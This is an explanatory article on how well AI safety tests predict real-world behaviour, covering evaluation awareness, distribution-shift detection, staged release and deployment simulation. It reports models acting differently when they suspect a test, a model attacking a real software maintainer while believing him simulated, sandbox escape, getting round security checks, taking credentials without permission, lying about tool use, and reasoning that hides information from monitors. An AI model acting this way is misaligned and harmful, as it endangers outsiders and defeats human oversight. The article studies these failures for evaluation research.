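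It is less clear how much of the gap this explains. If every attempt had done as well as those in which the model guessed correctly, success would have risen about 15 points, from 46.1% to 61.3%. If the figures were similar for each model, a rise of that size could close the smallest of the six gaps but less than half of the largest. The models with the largest gaps, however, also stated a wrong purpose most often, so their figures may have been worse than average. Some of the gap may also come from the comparison itself, because the test cases were only approximately matched to real ones. If the warnings in real Codex use are plainer than those in the test, models would do better in use even if they could not tell it from a test.

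The test was still useful for comparing models because, as OpenAI points out, those that scored better on it also tended to do better in use. But six models are weak evidence of a pattern, and a ranking doesn't show how often each model will misbehave. A test that exaggerates failures can also lead developers to make models less safe. If a developer responded to the low scores by training a model to obey every warning it reads, attackers could find it easier to control the model with fake warnings.

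### Real people taken for part of a test

The models Hsu and Arnesen studied were usually right when they suspected a test but often misjudged its purpose. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June 2026, made a more dangerous mistake that July, while AISI was giving it a cybersecurity exercise against a simulated target. The model went outside the exercise and tried to get harmful code into a software project maintained by a real person who had no connection to the exercise. It also created false accounts to pressure that person. Its reasoning referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", which suggests it took them to be part of the simulation.

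*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. The investigators recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet connection. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack, removed wording that wrongly described people as simulated, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

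After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task with 16 added statements, it attacked in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate under that instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Better information corrected the model's statements long before it changed its behaviour, which an honest mistake about the facts can't explain. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks, which would be another case of learning tied to its setting. They could not check this because they lacked details of the training.

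Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file written for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 17%, it gave the argument that the maintainer couldn't be a real stranger because a responsible exercise would never involve attacking one. It sometimes cited dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it was 2026. All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded whatever conclusions let a model finish its task.

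Anthropic has published its own analysis of the AISI incident and has investigated separate incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, one of which involved Mythos 5. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic also found that the model's reasoning was biased towards calling its targets simulated, and found similar problems in other Claude models. Anthropic concluded that its monitoring system, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in one of these cases, because the invalid reasoning made the actions look acceptable.

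Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in such situations. These results depend somewhat on how the question was worded. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what models said and what they did was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. In runs where models attacked, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

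The incident is a strong argument against dismissing a model's harmful behaviour in a simulation because the model correctly said it was in one. OpenAI has measured simulation awareness, a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated, at 0.76% in its internal use of models. Suppose a model calls its surroundings simulated in half of 1,000 test tasks and in 0.76% of a million real ones. It would be right 500 times and wrong 7,600 times, so about 94% of its statements that it is in a simulation would be false. If it behaves badly whenever it believes it is in a simulation, most of its bad behaviour will affect the real world.

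### Better training or better recognition of tests

Järviniemi and colleagues ran a larger test of 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a permitted target, and measured how often a model tried to attack outsiders. Models released after Mythos 5 did so much less often.

| Model | Runs | Attempted the attack | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
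| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

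The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it couldn't see how to carry out an attack, so a more able model with the same inclinations might well have attacked. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because it reached the length limit for its working text in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' replies were fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had believed they were real, though attacking outsiders was against its instructions either way.

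The newer Claude models may have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer models raised the possibility far more often, and in the recreated incident this suspicion generally led a model not to attack. Anthropic may have trained them to behave better, or they may have got better at recognising this kind of test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to alignment. The reasons the models gave don't settle which explanation is right, because a model that had recognised the test could also write that an attack was out of scope.

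We can work out how much awareness would be needed to explain the whole improvement. Suppose the newer models would still attack 60% of the time when they suspected nothing, and never when they suspected a test. If they suspected a test in a share *s* of runs, they would attack in

60% × (1 − *s*)

of them. To get down to the 1% of Opus 5, *s* would have to be about 98%, and for the 0.3% of Mythos 5.1 it would have to be 99.5%. That is high but not absurd, given the 96% that AISI found for the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. On the other hand, Anthropic's internal readings connected awareness to a choice in only 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. At 35%, awareness alone would have brought the attack rate down only to 39%, and training would have had to do the rest. Those readings come from different tests, and some of AISI's exercises may have been easier to recognise.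 They make it likely that training contributed something, but they can't tell us how often Mythos 5.1 would attack if it were sure that nobody was testing it.

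## How evaluators detect that a test is unrepresentative

If a model can distinguish a test from real use, the two must differ in some way. Evaluators can look for that difference if they have real cases to compare with the test, perhaps from an earlier version of the product.

### Telling test cases from real ones

Evaluators can check whether a test is representative by training a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to tell test cases from real ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) explains the method. Evaluators take equal numbers of test cases and real cases, label each with its origin, shuffle them and set some aside. They train the classifier on the rest, then count how often it correctly labels the cases they set aside. If both samples come from the same distribution, the classifier will be right about half the time, usually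 between about 47% and 53% with 1,000 cases set aside. A clearly higher accuracy means that the samples differ, and the evaluators can check which features the classifier relied on to see how they differ.

The accuracy also tells them something about the size of the difference. Suppose the classifier calls one group of situations "real" and all others "test". Its balanced accuracy *a* is the average of its accuracy on real cases and its accuracy on test cases:

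*a* = ½ × [group's share of use + (1 − group's share of test)]

This rearranges to

2*a* − 1 = group's share of use − group's share of test

The best possible classifier picks the group for which this difference is largest. That largest difference is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which we can write as *D*.

In the parcel example, handwritten and damaged labels make up 40% of the depot's labels but only 10% of the test's. The best classifier that uses only the kind of label therefore classifies those two kinds as "real" and printed labels as "test". It correctly classifies 40% of the depot's labels and 90% of the test's, so *a* is 65% and *D* is 0.30.

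*D* limits how far a test result can be from the result in use. If the machine fails equally often on each kind of label in both places, its two failure rates differ only because of the differences in weight. The positive differences add up to *D*, and no failure rate can be above 1, so the gap can't be more than *D*. The machine failed on 0.47% of labels in the test, so it will fail on at most 30.47% in the depot. The same limit applies to the average of any outcome scored from 0 to 1.

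The true rate in the depot was 2.66%, far below that limit, because the limit has to allow for a machine that fails on every handwritten and damaged label and never on a printed one. If the engineers know that the failure rates for all three kinds of label lie between 0.1% and 20%, they can multiply *D* by the width of that range to reduce the largest possible gap to about 6 percentage points.

The limit doesn't cover changes in how the system performs in the same situation. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proves a similar limit for classifiers and adds a separate term for changes in what counts as the right answer. For example, two people may get the same emails but disagree about which are spam. Comparing the emails would not reveal that a spam filter tested on one person's judgements will do badly for the other.

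Whether two situations count as the same also depends on what the evaluators record. Their classifier can't detect that the depot is darker than the laboratory if they give it only the kind of label, but it probably can if they give it the camera's pictures.

This matters most for systems that recognise tests, because such a system is a classifier. The system in the earlier example recognised 90% of tests and mistook 5% of real use for a test, so the distance between everything it observed in tests and everything it observed in use must have been at least 0.85. If evaluators could show that this distance was close to zero, they would know that the system couldn't behave well only under test.

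### Why a failed comparison proves little

Evaluators can't know that they have the best possible classifier. With any other classifier, 2*a* − 1 is at most *D* and may be far below it.

Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, show how easily a classifier can miss a difference between two sets of data. They generated two sets of 10,000 points from distributions that were identical except that about 1% of the second set came from a separate cluster. They then trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a point belonged to the second set. With the usual cutoff of 50% for assigning points to that set, the classifier did no better than chance, because errors on the other 99% of points hid the difference. When they raised the cutoff to 70%, it picked out 75 points from the second set and only 13 from the first, a gap that would arise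 by luck less than once in 1,000 tries.

A test that leaves out situations that make up just 1% of use can miss many failures. If the system fails in all of those situations, it will fail 10,000 times in every million uses.

More data helps, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can accurately estimate *D* from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions. They replace it with a distance that can be estimated because it counts only the differences a limited class of classifiers could find. That works well if the system under test also belongs to a limited class, but it is less reassuring for a large AI model, which may detect differences that the evaluators' classifier can't.

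When a classifier succeeds, evaluators know there is a difference but not whether it affects behaviour. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated safety test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate, the share of pairs in which the models chose the simulated transcript, was only 1% to 14% for the standard version of the test.

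Choosing between two transcripts is easier than judging one alone, so these results are not balanced accuracies. But if a judge is right in a share *c* of pairs, it follows that

*D* ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − *c*))

Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 98% of pairs, which implies a distance of at least 0.8. The distance limit therefore allows a gap of 80 percentage points or more, which is too loose to forecast behaviour.

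Some of that distance may come from the subject matter, because safety tests tempt a model to misbehave and most real conversations don't. A judge could then spot the test by looking for misbehaviour. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by including 10 sessions in which a model misbehaved among its 30 real sessions for comparison, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't identify a test.

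### Changing one feature at a time

Evaluators can check whether a difference between test and use matters by changing only that feature of the test and seeing if the behaviour changes. Engineers did this with diesel cars when they repeated a laboratory test with the air conditioning on. The most informative features to change are often incidental ones that should not affect behaviour.

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) applied the method to medical advice in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They used a language model to rewrite patients' messages, changing or removing the patient's gender or making the message sound less certain or more expressive, while trying to keep the medical content the same. Four language models and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient could manage at home, should see someone, or needed tests or other resources. The models' recommendations changed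 more than the students'. A test that uses only neat, neutral descriptions could therefore poorly predict how such models treat people who write differently. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old, and the rewriting may have changed more than the researchers intended.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used the method on a much larger scale. They built 11 scenarios in which an AI model could do something its users wouldn't want, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They set 12 features of the scenarios independently and at random in each run, so they could estimate the effect of every feature from the same runs.

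Some of the features could plausibly affect a model's choices, such as a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it. Others were incidental, including the date and the amount of irrelevant material in the scenario. Adding irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's misbehave less. It had almost no effect on Google's models, and OpenAI's gave mixed results. A test without irrelevant material could therefore make Anthropic's models look too safe and Meta's look too dangerous, and a ranking based on it could be wrong.

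The researchers measured effects as changes in odds. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tidy tests, which is odds of 5 to 95, and irrelevant material doubles those odds. In a workplace full of irrelevant emails, the odds would be 10 to 95, a rate of about 9.5%. Testers would need about 500 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting this change. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, they would need about 23,500 runs of each.

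Because misbehaviour is rare, testers often adjust a scenario until they see some, which can lead them to a false conclusion. Suppose a scenario threatens a model with replacement, and testers reword it until the model misbehaves. When they then remove the threat, the model misbehaves less. The model may have been reacting to the threat, but the testers had tuned the wording to that exact version, so almost any change might have reduced the misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by checking each adjustment on randomly chosen versions and models. They still doubt how well their results apply to ordinary use, because they designed the scenarios to provoke misbehaviour.

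Evaluators can change a feature of a test, such as the amount of irrelevant material, and see whether behaviour changes. If it does, they need to find out how much irrelevant material there is in use. If it doesn't, they have ruled out that feature, but not the ones nobody thought to change.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs during use

Evaluators can keep checking after release, when they no longer have to guess what real cases will look like. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently when they get unexpected inputs, so developers can add a detector that scores how unusual each input is. If the score passes a threshold, the system can hand the case to a person or stop.

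A perfect detector would send all of the parcel machine's damaged labels to a clerk. The machine would then fail on 0.73% of the labels it still handled, down from 2.66%. If the detector caught only 80% of the damaged labels, the failure rate would be about 1.15%.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of those but flags 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it will flag 90 unfamiliar ones and 495 familiar ones, so about 85% of its alarms will be false. The people who handle the alarms may soon stop paying attention to them.

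Recent results show that a detector can work very well on one kind of data and fail on another. *SABRE* (2026) compares detectors for image classifiers on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100.

| Detector | Natural photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 97.7 | 31.2 |
| Energy | 98.5 | 43.6 |
| MSP | 87.9 | 29.9 |

On the tissue images, all three detectors did worse than chance because they rated familiar tissue as stranger than unfamiliar images. Detectors that measure how far an input lies from the bulk of the familiar data did much better on these images. One of them, the Mahalanobis detector, also had the best average across 17 kinds of image in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), but it failed badly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Giving detectors more data sometimes only moved the failure to a different kind of image. Developers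 therefore have to test the detector too, and that test may be as unrepresentative as the test of the system.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, labelled the colours of unexpected objects and marks in 11,355 images. When these objects and marks were hard to detect, detectors usually did better on those that resembled the part of the image the classifier relied on. For example, if a classifier examines skin lesions, a stray mark would typically be easier to detect if it were the colour of a lesion.

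Detectors for systems that act over time must also be fast. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests eight detectors against nine kinds of anomaly, mainly in a simulated spacecraft landing. Corrupted sensor readings were easy to catch. The detector that best caught changes in how the craft responded to its controls took time to catch them, and a late warning may leave no time to hand over control.

An AI agent can also fail without any single strange input, such as by quietly giving up on a task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that compares each step of a run with steps from past successful runs and scores the run by its most unusual step. The detector needs no examples of failure. However, in the benchmark used to test it, the step marked as the mistake tends to come near the end of a run, so a method that always picks a late step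 can seem accurate.

Detection helps only if the system has something safe to do next. When the guidance unit on Ariane 5 encountered a number it couldn't store, it shut down, which made matters worse because the rocket couldn't fly without it. An automated car can usually pull over, though not always safely.

### Declared operating limits

Developers can also state in advance the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Makers of automated vehicles call these conditions the operational design domain. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft UN regulation from January 2026 required them to specify the geographic area, road types, road condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the traffic and other road users the vehicle can deal with.

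Declared limits on a system's use leave less to forecast. If a car has never driven in snow, nobody knows its failure rate there, but a rule that keeps it off snowy roads gives that rate almost no weight in the forecast. Testers can then concentrate on the situations that remain.

The car still has to detect when it is about to leave its limits, because snow can start mid-trip. The limits can also be too coarse, like the categories in a test. "Rain", for example, covers both drizzle and a storm that hides the lane markings. Developers also cannot exclude a danger that nobody has thought of.

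The UN rules therefore require more than declared limits. A UN forum adopted them in June 2026 as the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible, and must continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment. Sidley notes that the draft required manufacturers to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, but set no numerical performance targets.

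### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can also let a small group use a system first and expand access only if nothing goes wrong. The test then takes place in real use, so nobody has to imitate those conditions.

Suppose a product fails seriously in one session out of 10,000. With a million sessions a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. If the first stage of its release has only 1,000 sessions a day, it will fail about once every ten days, and the developer will probably have time to pause it before it fails again. However, the first failure will usually take longer to appear. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes about 30,000 sessions, or a month, to have a 95% chance of at least one failure.

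The developer also has to notice the failure. If monitoring catches one failure in five, an average of five will happen before the developer learns of the problem.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When OpenAI gave some of its staff access to the model that year, it misbehaved in several ways that the company's usual tests had not revealed. Earlier models generally stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it got past a security check by a series of steps that could each look acceptable in isolation. OpenAI's existing safeguards mostly judged one action at a time.

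OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, gave users more control, and added a monitor that reviews the whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

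This is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss. The evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem is weaker. The replays were few and did not always reproduce the misbehaviour, and several weeks without a serious incident is a short record. OpenAI says doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no figures. Tests based on past incidents also can't cover kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

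The first users may also be a poor sample. OpenAI's staff know far more about AI than most customers and use it for different work. A small release can't reveal problems that appear only at scale, such as the reaction of Kenya's teachers' union to a national hiring programme. A model that can distinguish a closely monitored early release from ordinary use could also behave well until the monitoring ends.

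Learning from use means that some failures happen in the real world first. During an internal evaluation, an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and posted its results on a public coding site, despite instructions to share them only within the company. The results improved a method for training a small language model, which was the subject of a public competition. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several participants had already seen it and used the idea in their entries, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. The leak did little harm because it revealed only a better training method, but closing the post could not undo it.

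## Building AI tests from real use

Before releasing a new AI model, a company can have it answer messages that users sent to an earlier model. The test situations then come from real use, and users don't see the answers, so the new model's mistakes don't reach them. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* and test it on the GPT-5 series.

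### Replaying old conversations

The researchers start with a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after the sampled message and have the new model write the next reply. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form, and the sample contains the third. GPT-5.4 would receive the first two questions with GPT-5.2's answers, then answer the third.

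An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add any they find to their list, fix the grading instructions for every kind, and have an AI grader count how often each one occurs. The sample contains each kind of situation about as often as users produce it, so the researchers use the sample's rates as their forecast without reweighting them. After release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

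Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts don't apply to those uses.

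For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026. These came after the release but were still blind, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. During the analysis, the team also found two errors in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had made deployment simulation look better by comparison. It corrected them after seeing the outcomes, so it doesn't treat the final comparison between deployment simulation and hard prompts as a strict test.

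### How good the forecasts were

A developer will first want to know whether each kind of misbehaviour is about to become more or less common. OpenAI's existing test for this used real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and it covered nine of the 20 categories. Over three releases, the real rates in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the existing test did so in seven (54%).

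Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in one category, extremism. All four models failed 0.0% of the extremism prompts, so the test could not show a change at any release. Counting these as misses is fair, because the real rate once rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies while the test result stayed at zero. The difference between the methods was small in the ten cases outside extremism, where deployment simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven times.

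The forecast rates were fairly close to the true ones overall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. But the much simpler method of assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 did equally well on GPT-5.4. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

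| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If the forecast rate was *p*, and *K* of *N* real replies showed the behaviour, the score is

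−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and lower is better. Deployment simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was no better than that of assuming no change. Common behaviours weigh heavily in this average. Without fabricated facts, deployment simulation would have come out ahead, and without lying about tools it would have been much further behind.

Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and it is hard to forecast such rates better than by assuming no change. Among the 11 that changed more, deployment simulation was closer than that assumption in eight. The larger changes matter more, but nobody knows in advance which categories will have them. Before release, a developer can see only where the forecast differs from the old rate. The two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The real rate then moved in the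 forecast direction in five of these and in the opposite direction in the other three, which are the last three rows of the table.

The score of 12 out of 13 looks better partly because it compares one simulation with another, so errors common to both cancel out. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Both were too low, but they correctly showed little change between the models. A developer could therefore multiply GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of GPT-5.4's simulated rate to GPT-5.2's. For harassment, this gives 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. However, the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse.

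### The worst miss

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people start different conversations with the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues took real GPT-5.4 conversations after the release and had GPT-5.4 continue them a second time. The model and the conversation openings were now the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the environment. The total error is the product of two ratios:

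real rate / forecast = (real rate / simulated rate with new openings) × (simulated rate with new openings / forecast)

The first ratio is the error from the environment and the second is the error from the openings. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so in the calculator case the openings can account for a factor of at most 2.5 and the environment must account for at least 8.

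Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. A software mismatch is easier to fix than a change in what users ask, because engineers can copy their own software exactly but can't collect questions that users haven't asked yet. Still, the GPT-5.4 forecasts can't show how well the fix works.

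The openings also need attention, because rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. This suggests sampling only the most recent conversations, but OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation.

### Whether the model notices

Conversations with real users should give a model few signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for simulated conversations.

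The clues in the traditional tests were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The false alarms in real use came largely from people trying out the model informally or wanting help with schoolwork. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* adds that tool errors and unexpected file changes can make a model suspect a test in both real and simulated use.

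The model's written reasoning showed the same pattern. Mentions of an alignment test appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in traditional alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about oversight appeared in 62% to 76% of those runs and in 0.12% of real conversations. The simulated rates were all within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

In the formula for detection, *d* would be 5.1% and *e* 5.38%. A model that judged as this detector did could show a gap of at most 0.3 percentage points between simulation and use, however differently it behaved when it suspected a test. But this was an easy case for the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. In a real forecast, a different model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might notice. Nearly equal rates on one question also don't rule out a difference that a detector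 trained on both kinds of transcript could find.

### Simulated tools

A chat reply depends mainly on the conversation so far. A coding agent also reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, and a single task can involve hundreds of these steps. OpenAI can't recreate that whole environment, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. So it uses another model to simulate the tools, making up a plausible result for each command the agent issues.

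Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding tool. To measure realism, they showed a judge model the shared beginning of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. When the simulator had no extra resources, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that date in which it could run commands, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. With all four, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

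The simulator and the judge had been improved alternately over eight rounds, so the judge was already capable, but a stronger one might still find differences that it missed. The record of the original task is also less useful when the new model takes different steps from the old one, which is when a forecast matters most.

OpenAI has since used the method on a much stronger model. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It raised 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, a 53% reduction. If we treat the flags as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%.

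The simulation also found kinds of failure that narrower tests had missed. In one hand-built test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer, and in another it never attacked a planted target. But in the simulation, when a user asked it to look into duplicate notifications, it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages without asking.

The comparison with Sol is less reliable than it looks from the counts. The monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. A model that wrote down less of this information would get fewer flags even if it behaved just as badly.

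Astra may also have noticed the simulation. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, so the awareness visible in its reasoning does not explain the improvement. The judge mistook Astra's simulated endings for real ones 42.6% of the time, somewhat less often than in the earlier experiment. OpenAI regards the result mainly as evidence about its internal use of Astra.

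### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models continue 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the results with real use.

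The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a weak signal, but surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonest behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this increase could be due to chance.

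Average errors hide which behaviours public chat data predict poorly. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked separately at six behaviours involving tool use and long tasks, and found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so the sample contained little for an agent to do. Even so, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at roughly its real rate.

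Researchers can also use public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies continue 10,000 WildChat conversations, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

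The two methods may rank models similarly because small failures in everyday chat reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Or both may mostly measure general quality, such as following instructions and admitting uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure which explanation is right. The agreement is weak evidence for the first, because newer models tended to score better on both measures, and any two measures on which scores improve with each generation will rank models in much the same order. Another limitation is that an OpenAI model graded OpenAI's models, although using an older OpenAI model as the grader hardly changed the order.

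### Rare failures and new abilities

Replaying a sample of conversations can't reveal a failure too rare to appear in it. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If a service handled a billion conversations a day, that failure would happen 100 times a day.

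The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind, and Williams and colleagues conclude that none was more common than about 0.003%. A failure at that rate would occur about 20 times in their sample of 700,000. The conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a kind of failure that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for this is thin. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that was one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about when they checked.

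Importance sampling, which testers also use for rare hard situations, can help estimate the risk of rare harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies it by building unsafe versions of the model. Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer to some question once in a million tries, and an unsafe version does so once in ten. A thousand samples from the unsafe version will contain about 100 harmful answers. The researchers then weight each one by the real model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. This gives an estimate of the real model's risk on that question, but testers still have to think of the question themselves.

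New abilities are a harder problem because people don't ask a model to do things they know it can't do. Old conversations therefore contain few requests that only the new model could handle, and weighting can't add requests that nobody made. The method also generates only one turn at a time. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments don't show how a model will behave when it works on its own for days. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI concluded that tests should match real tasks in length as well as kind.

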